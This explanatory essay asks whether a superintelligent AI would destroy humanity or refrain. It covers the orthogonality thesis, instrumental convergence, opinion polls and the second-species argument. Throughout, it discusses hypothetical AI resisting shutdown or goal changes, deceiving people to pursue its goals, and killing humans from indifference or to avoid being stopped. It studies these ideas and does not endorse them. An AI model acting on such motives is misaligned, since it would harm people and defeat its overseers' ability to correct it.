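# Would a more intelligent AI wipe out humanity or refuse to do harm?

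## The question and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. People often make one of two opposite predictions about how one would treat humanity. Some expect that it would find a reason to destroy humanity and have the power to do it. Others expect it to refuse, because anything so intelligent would see that killing everyone is wrong, or at least that it had nothing to gain by it.

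People who give either answer in its simplest form infer what an AI would want from how intelligent it is. The more careful pessimists argue that intelligence determines very little about what an AI wants, so a superintelligence could want almost anything, and many of the things it could want would be bad for people.

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which describes an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains across the board, "including scientific creativity, general wisdom, and social skills". Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify, because it could do only one thing. The scientific community knows more than any person, but it does not qualify either, because it is not a single mind that someone could hold a conversation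 with. "General wisdom" is an awkward part of the definition. In ordinary speech, a wise person has sensible aims as well as effective ways of reaching them. If a superintelligence had to be wise in that sense, it would behave well by definition.

### Goals and intelligence

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps to reach a final goal. For someone saving money to pay for a sick child's treatment, the money is an instrumental goal, and they would stop saving for it if the treatment became free. Final goals do not lapse in this way, because they do not depend on serving another goal.

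Saying that an AI "wants" something need not imply here that it has feelings. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, offers an informal test that a system could pass without any inner life. Under this test, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. His example in *General Purpose Intelligence* is a machine that ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, which means ice cream is among its goals.

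"Intelligence" is more ambiguous, because writers on the subject use the word in two senses. In the narrow sense it means instrumental rationality, the skill of choosing effective means to whatever goals one has. Bostrom (2012) explicitly adopts this sense in *The Superintelligent Will*, describing it as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A machine that counted grains of sand very efficiently and defeated every attempt to interrupt the count would be highly intelligent in this sense.

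In the wide sense, intelligence also includes the ability to judge the goals themselves. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, call this general intelligence and cite human beings as evidence that it exists. A person brought up to care only about counting sand could reflect on that goal and reject it. Müller and Cannon see no obvious reason why a mind greater than ours should lack this ability, and they say the standard argument for AI risk switches between the two senses of intelligence.

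*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) tries to end the confusion by using "intelligence" for pursuing a goal that a system has already accepted and "wisdom" for asking whether the goal is worth pursuing. This distinction makes the terms clearer, but it cannot show whether a system that is highly intelligent in this sense would also become wise.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation between intelligence and values. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved in organisms that had to stay alive, and that what an organism learns depends on what it needs, so evolved intelligence has values from the start. This is plausible for animals, but it would show only that intelligence comes with some values, which could be harmful or benign. It also leaves open how far this applies to machines that did not evolve.

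"Rational" also has two meanings. In one view, which philosophers trace to David Hume, reason serves desires and cannot choose between them, so an agent is rational only relative to its goals. In the other, which they trace to Immanuel Kant, some ends are more rational than others, and fully rational agents would tend to agree on them. A 2015 essay on Oxford University Press's blog applies both views to superintelligence. If the Humean view is right, a superintelligent agent could keep any desires, no matter how much it learned. Under one popular requirement of rationality, it should even resist changes to its desires, since a future self with different ones would stop pursuing its present goals. The essay adds that a Kantian agreement, if there is one, might bind only agents with conscious plans and values, and a machine could be extremely good at manipulating its surroundings without being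 such an agent.

An example from Derek Parfit illustrates the difference. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to whatever will happen to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that and needs only the weaker point, which is hard to deny, that the man might still be excellent at planning. So "no rational being would turn the world into paperclips" may be true in the Kantian sense of "rational" and false in the Humean one, and anyone who relies on the sentence has to say which sense they mean.

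### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom calls the independence of intelligence and goals the orthogonality thesis. It holds that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" here in its narrow, instrumental sense.

The words "more or less" cover some exceptions. A very simple system would lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal. It would also need some processing power to connect a goal to the way it makes decisions. And a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, and could modify itself, would not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, who defends the thesis, concedes for reasons like these that it "taken literally, is false". He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that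 writing them down would take five planets' worth of material. He defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal outside those two groups.

These exceptions rule out goals that are unwieldy or self-defeating. A cruel or pointless goal can be simple and workable, so the exceptions don't imply that a superintelligence would have to be kind.

The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser from Bostrom's 2003 paper. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a bad mistake in designing a goal system and creates a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists any attempt to alter this goal and turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The goal is deliberately dull and involves no malice. The machine makes no error of reasoning in the narrow sense, and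 it need not be ignorant of ethics. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, points out that the orthogonality thesis is compatible with a superintelligence that gives the best available answers to moral questions and writes first-rate ethics papers but has no interest in acting on any of it.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, though people often take it for a forecast. Bostrom states in a footnote that it concerns logical possibility and implies nothing about how easy it would be to give a superintelligence some particular goal. Arbital's encyclopedia entry, *Orthogonality Thesis*, describes it as a claim about the space of possible designs, which includes both AIs that make paperclips and AIs that are nice. The thesis does not cover which of them a human researcher would want to build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective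 Altruism Forum, argues that readers tend to confuse "There are very few impossible pairings of high intelligence and motivation" with "high intelligence is about equally likely to come with any motivation". The second claim does not follow from the first, because some possible pairings may be much more likely than others.

So if the thesis is true, a superintelligence would not necessarily be good, but the thesis doesn't establish how likely one is to be bad. As Dung notes, someone could accept it and still believe that the learning that produces great intelligence would very probably also produce decent goals. Anyone who thinks harm is likely needs further premises about how AI systems acquire their goals and what agents with most goals would do.

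### Reasons to destroy, reasons to refrain

An AI might wipe out humanity for any of three different reasons. One is contempt, where the AI regards humans as lesser beings whose lives count for little, much as many people regard insects. The AI must therefore have a view about the relative worth of different creatures, and care about worth.

An indifferent AI need not have any view of humans. It pursues some other goal, which takes land, energy and matter that people depend on. The forum post *But why would the AI kill us?* quotes a much-repeated line by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of atoms that it can use for something else. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for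 their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

The remaining reason is to avoid being stopped. Humans might switch the AI off, rewrite its goals or build a rival to it, so the AI might calculate that its goal is safer with nobody around to interfere.

Indifference and fear both depend on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same means, such as resources and continued existence. Bostrom writes that human beings "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources". An AI could have one of these motives without the other. If it were too strong for anyone to stop, it would have no reason to fear people but might still want the land they live on. An AI that needed very little might leave the land alone and still kill to prevent a shutdown. Contempt does not depend on instrumental convergence,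 and it could motivate an AI that needed nothing from humans and had no reason to fear them.

Restraint means not harming humans although one could, for whatever reason. Its defenders derive it from intelligence in several ways, and the best known is moral insight. If a superintelligence reasons better than people in every other field, Dung writes in setting out the view he goes on to criticise, one should expect it to reason better about morality too, and so to recognise that harming people is wrong. The argument has more parts than it seems to:

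- It usually assumes moral realism, the view that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks. Without such truths it is unclear what the superior mind would be discovering.
- It credits the AI with moral competence, the ability to know, predict and explain moral judgements.
- It needs moral motivation as well, which is caring about acting morally. A skilled confidence trickster knows exactly what his victims would count as a betrayal, and the knowledge helps him to betray them.

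Moral internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is thereby motivated to do it. If it is true, there is no gap between competence and motivation. Under moral externalism, a person or a machine could sincerely and correctly judge an act to be right and have no motivation to do it.

The argument from goal revision doesn't require moral truths. On this account, an intelligent agent would eventually examine its own goal and give up one like making paperclips, perhaps because it seemed arbitrary or an accident of how somebody built the agent. The objection is that an agent has an instrumental reason to keep its present final goals from being changed, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. For example, an agent that wants paperclips will expect fewer of them if it stops wanting them.

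Sparing humanity out of self-interest requires even less of the AI. It could have any goal, however odd, and care nothing for morality, as long as it found living humans more useful than dead ones or getting rid of them more trouble than it was worth. *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the online companion to Soares and Yudkowsky's book, lists two such hopes among readers' questions: that humans would remain useful as trading partners, and that in so large a universe an AI could simply leave people alone. The site's general answer is that humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem. Such restraint would also last only as long as sparing humans served the AI's goal better than getting rid of them. Bostrom writes that the behaviour of an AI whose goal was to calculate the digits of pi "would instantly take a sinister turn" if it came to expect more digits from a world without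 people.

An AI might also refrain from harm because its designers succeeded in making it care about people, rather than because it is intelligent. In 2003, Bostrom saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose highest goal was to serve humanity and which had no desire to revolt. Armstrong concludes that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals, so designers have to work carefully to instil the goals they value. This complicates any appeal to how existing systems behave, because a chatbot's refusal to help a poisoner may come from its training, in which case it is not evidence that intelligence leads to kindness.

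### Moral skill without moral motives

Bostrom's 2003 paper contains both the optimists' best premise and the pessimists' main worry. Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could do ethics better than human thinkers, to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning and weighing evidence. He therefore proposed that people unsure how to evaluate an outcome could ask the machine to estimate what they would have concluded after very long and careful thought, with more memory and better intelligence. They could also ask it to work out what they meant by a badly worded request.

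Yet in the same paper he held that the designers would set the machine's original motivations, and that humanity's entire future might depend on that choice. This is consistent with the earlier claim, because an agent that knows what people would want on reflection could use that knowledge either to give it to them or to deceive them for long enough to build its factories.

Bostrom also argued that the original choice of goal would tend to last. If an agent's top goal is X, and it foresees that changing itself to want Y instead would make X less likely, it will not make the change, because it judges the change by its present goal. He offered this as reassurance that a superintelligence that started out friendly would not deliberately rid itself of its friendliness, just as a true friend wants to go on caring about you. But by the same reasoning, a machine that started with the wrong goal,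 such as making paperclips, would keep that goal too.

Bostrom limited the argument to a superintelligence with a definite goal structure and a clearly marked goal at the top, and he recommended building one that way so that the argument would apply. It need not apply to human beings, who have competing drives and ideals and often no identifiable top goal. The developers of today's large language models train a neural network on text and then on feedback about its behaviour, rather than writing a top goal into it by hand.

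## What experts and the public believe

Since 2023, pollsters have repeatedly asked Americans about AI and human extinction. The share giving the worried answer has ranged from 4% to 53%, depending on the question. These polls measure fear, and people can fear AI while holding almost any view of what a superintelligence would want. Two researchers in Britain have come closer to measuring those views by studying whether people expect a more intelligent machine to be more moral.

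### Recent polls

In an online YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 US adult citizens, 45% were very (18%) or somewhat (27%) concerned about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on ...". Another 38% were not very or not at all concerned, and the rest were unsure. The survey ran from March 31 to April 2, 2026, and had a margin of error of 3.8 points.

Other worries about AI were much stronger. In the same poll, 63% were very concerned about misleading deepfakes, 57% about a decline in human oversight of decisions and 45% about lost jobs. General concern about AI is therefore a poor measure of concern about extinction. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults that March, found that 80% were concerned about AI in general, but the published results cover topics such as work, schools and the military, not extinction.

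The highest figure comes from Yahoo/YouGov (2025), who interviewed 1,770 US adults from October 23 to 27, 2025, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. Respondents rated the likelihood of various statements about AI's future, which Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'* (2025) quotes. Of those respondents, 53% called "AI will destroy humanity" somewhat or very likely. 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could not control it, and 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Those two shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% must have called both likely. The answers don't look like settled forecasts, and some respondents may have been unsure and rated two incompatible futures "somewhat likely".

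The most recent poll found a much lower number. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction. The online magazine The Argument ran the poll between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues, and 25% said extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue. Jain attributes this to the danger staying theoretical for people until they see effects in their own lives. Many of these voters may also not have held the belief very firmly, or may have expected extinction long after their own deaths.

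### How the wording changes the result

Opinion may have shifted between October 2025 and June 2026, but the questions also differed. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably be very concerned about it and still call it unlikely. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) pointed out that "concerned" is also ambiguous, because respondents might take it to mean how probable the outcome is, how terrible it would be, or how anxious they feel about it.

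YouGov tested some effects of question wording and order in April 2023. In its first poll, of 20,810 US adults, 46% were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. But YouGov had just asked them about AI overtaking human intelligence and about a proposed pause in AI development, and the pause question mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". After criticism that this had primed people, YouGov polled another 1,000 citizens from April 7 to 11. It dropped the intelligence question, asked about the pause later, listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction, and let respondents say that AI ending humanity was impossible, which 10% did. Again, 46% were very or somewhat concerned, so the earlier questions seem to have made little difference.

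AI ranked fifth among the possible causes of humanity's end that respondents were asked about, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). A quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity, which suggests that many people will express concern about almost any catastrophe a pollster names.

YouGov had also asked about the end of the human race from any cause, before mentioning particular ones, and 43% were concerned. That is slightly fewer than were concerned about AI alone. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event more likely than a broader event that includes it. Similarly, when YouGov asked 2,177 citizens between February 18 and March 1, 2026, about "a technology" ending the human race, 41% were concerned, compared with 45% who were concerned about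 AI a month later. That four-point gap could be due to chance.

Poll results depend partly on the time limit in the question. In one of its April 2023 polls, YouGov asked how likely AI was to end humanity, without giving a time limit, and 44% answered at least somewhat likely. Later that month, Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 US adults, and 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, while 22% thought so for 50 years. Rethink Priorities also used different answer labels and a different source of respondents from YouGov, so the time limit may not explain the whole drop from 44%. The difference between 9% and 22% is easier to interpret because both figures come from the same survey.

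Rethink Priorities also asked people to choose the single most likely cause of human extinction. Only 4% chose AI, while 42% chose nuclear war. Asked about everyday life, 72% said they worried only a little or not at all about the negative effects of AI.

YouGov's question about concern has stayed similar enough over the years to give a rough trend. The share of people concerned was 46% in April 2023 and had fallen to 36% by around the end of November 2024, according to the marketing publication MarketingProfs. YouGov (2025) found it rising again after March 2025, and it was 45% in spring 2026. Public concern was about the same after three years in which AI systems became far more capable.

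### What people are afraid of

None of these pollsters asked respondents why AI would kill everyone. Someone who thinks it likely may be imagining a superintelligence that wants the planet for something else. They may also be imagining a case where the AI has no reason of its own, such as a military system that launches missiles by mistake or a terrorist who uses AI to design a disease.

A pollster would count Jerry Hildenbrand, who wrote the Android Central column, among those who fear AI, though he does not think AI would decide to harm people. He says he would have answered mostly as the majority did, and he thinks AI could lead humanity towards extinction. But he does not believe machinery is intelligent, and he expects the damage to come from scammers and others who use AI to deceive people, until society becomes a dystopia.

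Of the surveys, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) includes the question closest to one about AI's motives. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults for it between September 29 and October 5, 2025, and the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with AI risk, published it. Sixty-four percent called "systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways" a good reason not to develop AI that matches human experts, and 66% called humanity's potential extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI.

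These answers don't show much about how people think the harm would happen. The survey covered twelve risks, including mass unemployment and the concentration of power, and each got between 59% and 66%. Such similar scores suggest a general unease. Another 23% called extinction a *bad* reason not to build superhuman AI, perhaps because they thought it improbable or because the wording confused them.

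Among respondents who did well on a test of what AI can already do, 79% considered extinction a good reason to hold back, compared with 48% of those who did badly. But respondents earned marks for saying that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown, so those who scored well had already accepted part of the case for worry.

The polls do not test whether the public thinks exterminating humanity would be the rational choice for a superior mind, so neither the 53% nor the 45% is evidence of that belief.

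### What AI researchers think

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the best-known survey of experts. In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. It ran a smaller round, with 1,580 respondents, in December 2024.

In the 2023 round, the researchers answered different versions of the extinction question. The median answer was 5% for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species, and 10% for a version limited to cases caused by human inability to control advanced AI. The narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one, so the researchers as a group were inconsistent in the same way as YouGov's respondents. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% gave a probability of at least 10%.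 Since the question covers disempowerment as well as extinction, a researcher could give a high number without expecting anyone to be killed.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two broad groups: those who see AI as a tool that people can control, and those who see it as an agent that people may not be able to control. Most (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the claim on which much of the case for expecting harm depends, and the least worried experts were also the least familiar with such concepts.

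Some of them may know the idea without the name. It is also unclear whether reading about the risks makes people worry about AI, because people who already worry have more reason to read about them. Still, the split Field found differs from the disagreement over whether great intelligence makes a mind good. An expert who sees AI as a controllable tool needn't expect a superintelligence to be kind, since on that view its aims are those of its users.

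Simply having worked in technology seems to make little difference to whether people worry about human extinction. In a February 2026 YouGov poll, 43% of people who had ever worked in the industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all respondents.

### Whether people expect a smarter machine to be more moral

Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, tested whether ordinary people link intelligence and morality in the way the orthogonality thesis warns against. They preregistered all nine of their studies, which had 3,895 participants in total. Preregistration makes it harder for researchers to choose a convenient analysis after seeing the data.

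Four of these were pilot studies about AI alone. In one, participants read either an optimistic or a pessimistic expert account of how intelligent AI would become. Those who read the optimistic account expected future AI to be more moral and trustworthy, but also more dangerous. Another pilot illustrated an AI's intelligence with a breakthrough in vaccine research. Because such a breakthrough is morally good as well as clever, Myers and Everett used more neutral descriptions afterwards.

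In the five main studies, participants read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. In Study 1a, 695 participants read that experts had found Tom or OmegaAI to be either extremely high or very low in intelligence, and had to assume that the experts were right. They then used a seven-point scale to rate how moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected him or it to be. They rated both Tom and OmegaAI as more moral when the experts had found high intelligence rather than low.

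In Study 1b, each of 739 participants rated morality before and after an increase in intelligence. Tom began with very low intelligence and took a pill that raised it to a superhuman level, while a breakthrough in machine learning did the same for OmegaAI. Tom's morality rating rose by about 0.2 points and OmegaAI's by about 1.1.

A rise in "morality" might just mean that people expect a smarter machine to understand moral rules better, which the orthogonality thesis allows. The remaining studies therefore measured moral competence and moral motivation separately. The competence questions covered knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining why an act was right or wrong, while the motivation questions covered concern to avoid harm, willingness to help others, and fairness. Myers and Everett also narrowed the definition of intelligence, telling participants to think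 only of the ability to achieve whatever goal Tom or OmegaAI was working towards, which is essentially Bostrom's instrumental sense.

Participants expected greater intelligence to bring more concern for other people, although that definition, taken literally, gives no reason to expect this. In Study 2b, which had 362 participants, the boost in intelligence raised ratings of moral competence by about 2.4 points for both the man, Tom, and the AI, OmegaAI. Ratings of moral motivation rose by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 for OmegaAI. Cohen's d, which measures a difference relative to the spread of the ratings, was 0.56 for Tom's motivation (a medium effect by the usual conventions) and 1.07 for OmegaAI's (a large one).

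The evidence for a difference between the man and the AI is weaker than the evidence for the basic finding. Study 2a, which compared separate groups of participants, found no such difference for moral motivation. Study 3 didn't find one either. Its 365 participants directly stated how much they thought the boost would change each trait, and they expected moral motivation to increase by almost the same amount in the AI (d = 0.92) as in the man (d = 0.89).

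The larger jump in Study 2b may partly reflect where each agent started. This explanation fits the trust ratings, where OmegaAI began about 1.8 points behind Tom and gained about 2 points from the boost while Tom barely changed, so the AI did little more than catch up. People may assume that a man of very low intelligence can still mean well, but not that a very limited machine can.

The ratings could overstate the size of the effects for other reasons too. Participants in Study 1a were asked to answer "given" the agent's high intelligence, and they had almost no other information about it. The question about fairness mentioned being unbiased and impartial, which someone might attribute to any computer without thinking that it cares about anybody. These problems do not easily explain the result of Study 3, where participants could have left the slider for moral motivation at "remain the same"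 but on average moved it well above that.

### How AI can seem both trustworthy and dangerous

More intelligence made OmegaAI seem more trustworthy in all five main studies. It did not reliably make it seem safer:

| Study | Trust in OmegaAI | Danger from OmegaAI | Danger from Tom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1a: high or low intelligence | higher | no difference | lower |
| 1b: before and after a boost | higher | no fall | higher |
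| 2a: high or low goal-achieving ability | higher | no difference | no difference |
| 2b: before and after a boost in that ability | higher | slightly lower | higher |
| 3: change people expect from a boost | higher | higher | higher |

The fall in Study 2b was small (d = −0.17), and Myers and Everett call the evidence for it weak. In Study 3, the same participants expected the boost to make OmegaAI both more trustworthy and more dangerous.

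These views are consistent, because how dangerous something is depends on both how likely it is to do harm and how much harm it could do. Suppose somebody thinks that greater intelligence would halve the chance of an AI turning on people, but would also let it kill millions instead of ten. That person should trust its intentions more and still be more afraid of it. An AI could also be dangerous without bad intentions, through an accident or because of who controls it.

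Study 3 gives some support to this explanation. Participants who expected a larger rise in moral motivation also expected more trustworthiness and less danger, whereas an expected rise in moral competence did not predict lower expected danger. Myers and Everett suggest that intelligence raises perceived danger because the agent can do more, but also lowers it because people assume the agent means better. Which effect is stronger could depend on how a study presents the AI, which would explain the inconsistent results. Myers and Everett worry that people may underestimate the risk from capable AI because they assume it has good motives.

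Myers and Everett recruited their main samples from British users of Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Such samples don't necessarily represent Britain, let alone other countries. The participants rated imaginary agents and didn't have to rely on OmegaAI for anything. Earlier work by Koverola and colleagues, which Myers and Everett discuss, found the opposite for humans. People associated superhuman intelligence from brain technology with immorality. Tom's pill is a similar enhancement, but it slightly raised his morality rating, so the details of the story may matter a good deal.

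Americans are much less trusting when asked about real AI. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 64% had little or no trust in AI to make ethical decisions. Only 10% thought it was better than professionals at complex ethical decisions, and 13% expected it to be better in ten years. The rise was larger for diagnosing medical conditions, from 22% now to 31% in ten years.

That doesn't refute the British experiments, in which participants had to accept that the AI was superhumanly intelligent and knew little else about it. People thinking about actual products can also consider what they know about the companies that make them. People may be most inclined to infer good motives from intelligence when they have no such information.

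### What prominent figures have said

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2025 book is a prominent statement of the pessimistic view. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, also regards the danger as real. At the Ai4 conference in August 2025, he proposed reducing the danger by building "maternal instincts" into AI. As the political scientist Majid Rafizadeh summarises the idea, the AI should value human well-being as a mother values her child, even when the child is far less capable.

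Hinton's proposal assumes that an AI will not become caring just by becoming more intelligent. Otherwise, developers could simply make it more intelligent. His example is a mother, who looks after her baby because of instinct and her attachment to that child. More intelligent people do not automatically feel the same way about other people's babies.

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, told Tucker Carlson in a television interview in April 2023 that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to annihilate humans, because they are an interesting part of it. His argument depends on the AI having that goal, although people often hear it as a claim that intelligence itself leads to restraint. A superintelligence that wanted to make paperclips would have no reason to spare humans for being interesting. Even a curious one might keep only a small number of humans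 for study, which would preserve the species without treating people well.

Rafizadeh comes closer to saying that intelligence itself brings kindness. In a column for Arab News in October 2026, he wrote that the most intelligent people he meets tend to be among the kindest, and asked whether a far greater intelligence might find cruelty and domination self-defeating. He does not predict this outcome and accepts that catastrophe remains possible, but he adds that people who expect AI to dominate may be projecting human habits onto it. He also says he is not using "intelligence" in its traditional sense, and associates it with taking other people's perspectives and an aversion to unnecessary suffering. This risks making a superintelligence kind by definition, as does Bostrom's use of the word "wisdom" in his definition.

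## The argument from how humans treat other species

Many people who fear superintelligence reason from what humans have done to other animals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans. Gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow," Russell writes in a passage reproduced in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*.

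In full, the argument goes like this:

1. Humans dominate other species because humans are more intelligent.
2. Humans treat less intelligent species as dispensable.
3. A superintelligence would stand to humans as humans stand to gorillas, or to ants.
4. So a superintelligence would treat humans as dispensable.

In his passage, Russell claims less than this, and so does Bostrom. According to the Oxford Martin School's page on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), our fate would come to depend on the machine as the gorillas' fate now depends on us. But a species can depend on another and still do well, so we can't infer destruction from dependence without premise 2.

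The argument is also commonly called the "second species argument", as in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*. AI Impacts quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who likes the comparison as a way to prompt intuitions but calls it "very far from airtight logic".

### Contempt and indifference

Contempt and indifference could each explain why humans treat animals as dispensable, so premise 2 has two versions.

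Scott (2019), a student paper, states unusually clearly the version of the argument based on contempt. If people teach an AI that human lives matter more than animal lives because humans are more intelligent, an AI more intelligent than people could apply the same standard and conclude that its own kind matters more than ours. Scott adds that an AI might pick up this prejudice from us even if nobody means to teach it.

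This version works only if the AI ranks beings by intelligence and cares about the ranking, which a paperclip maximiser would not. Intelligence is also probably not the standard people use. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) compares the answers of language models with those of 296 US citizens in dilemmas about whom to save. The people consistently chose a human over a chimpanzee, even when the chimpanzee had the greater cognitive capacity. When both individuals belonged to the same species, people only weakly favoured the more capable one. Their main rule was to favour humans, their own species, and an AI that copied that rule literally would put humans first.

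The language models came closer to what Scott fears. They did not systematically favour humans over equally capable chimpanzees, but they gave more weight to cognitive ability than people did. This is only weak evidence of contempt, because the dilemmas did not involve choosing between an AI and a human, and someone who would save the cleverer of two drowning strangers may still value the other's life.

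The version of the argument that rests on indifference doesn't require any ranking of species. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces a well-known example that the physicist Stephen Hawking gave while answering questions from the public on Reddit. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project probably doesn't hate ants, but if there is an anthill in the area to be flooded, the ants will drown. The engineer has a goal that conflicts with the ants' goals and the power to carry it out. Intelligence matters here only because it provides that power.

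*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) illustrates harm without malice with an anthill in the path of a motorway and with pigs, which people cage because they like bacon, not because they want to enslave them. It also claims that a superintelligence may be more indifferent the wider the gap in intelligence, but this doesn't follow from the examples. A machine that cares only about paperclips already has no concern for humans, so a wider gap would make it more able to remove them but couldn't make it care less.

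The comparison with ants supports a weaker conclusion than people usually draw from it. Builders destroy the colonies on their sites, but ants in general remain abundant. For the same indifference to end humanity, the AI's project would have to cover nearly the whole planet or damage something that people everywhere need. Whether an AI with an arbitrary goal would have such a project depends on instrumental convergence, which the comparison assumes without argument.

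### Whether intelligence explains human dominance

Premise 1 is less obvious than it sounds, because more intelligent species don't generally dominate less intelligent ones among other animals. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* points out that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith similarly notes that the fate of mice was never up to chimpanzees. He adds that a single human with no education or help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

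Humans may therefore have become dominant because of culture, the ability to pass on knowledge and build on what earlier generations learned. If so, premise 1 is wrong as it stands, but this isn't very comforting, because non-human agents could also form groups and create technology, as Carlsmith says. An AI that has learned from a large part of what humans have written would also start with much of our accumulated culture.

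The premise also leaves out motivation. Richard Ngo, who defends the second species argument in *AGI safety from first principles*, thinks that humans succeeded because of a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as their intelligence. An intelligent machine without that drive might not do anything comparable. His version therefore needs a separate argument that AI systems will pursue large, long-term goals, and this is the step he is least sure of.

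In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) raises a more radical challenge, doubting that general intelligence is a good survival strategy at all. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without it, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, which already faces dangers of its own making. But Klotz accepts that humans dominate the planet now. Even if intelligence makes a species powerful but short-lived, gorillas are no better off while humans are in power, and humans would be no better off under a superintelligence that eventually destroyed itself.

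Premise 3 has its own weakness because gorillas did not design humans. As Carlsmith says, people can control many aspects of how they build an AI, including to some extent what it wants. The argument's conclusion also depends heavily on the choice of gorillas and ants as examples. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* offers another possible model, mutualism, in which both species benefit.

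### Whether an AI would want to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the fear of AI takeover comes from confusing intelligence with a particular kind of ambition. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) writes that these stories "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean the ability to achieve goals, so the goals themselves have to come from somewhere else. He argues that despots and serial killers exist because natural selection shaped the brains of one primate species, and he sees no reason to expect the same desires in a machine that nobody bred for them.

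The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun develop the point in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal fight for dominance but do not make it want to. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight over mates. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking is more closely related to testosterone than to intelligence. They also conclude that AI systems have no survival instinct because they never had to survive natural selection.

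Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, makes the same objection in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, published in Scientific American. He says doomsday scenarios often depend on a "false analogy between natural intelligence and artificial intelligence".

This is a good objection to the AI shown in films and to the idea that a superior mind would naturally want to rule, but it is much less effective against the example of the engineer and the anthill. In *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, a reply to Shermer in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Torres (2017) writes that no serious expert is worried about an evil or power-hungry machine. According to Torres, specialists in AI safety constantly warn against projecting human psychology onto AI, and many of them are worried precisely because an artificial mind might be so unlike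 ours. They are concerned about a very powerful system with the wrong goal. Such a system could do harm without any urge to dominate, just as builders kill ants and a bulldozer with its throttle jammed open can wreck a city.

Pinker's main premise is very close to the orthogonality thesis. If goals are separate from intelligence, a superintelligence need not want to conquer anyone, but it need not care about anyone either. The dominance objection therefore doesn't support the hope that intelligence brings kindness. In the same essay, Pinker is also calm because he expects engineers to build in safeguards as they go along. He based this partly on AI progress being "hype-defyingly slow", a description that now looks wrong.

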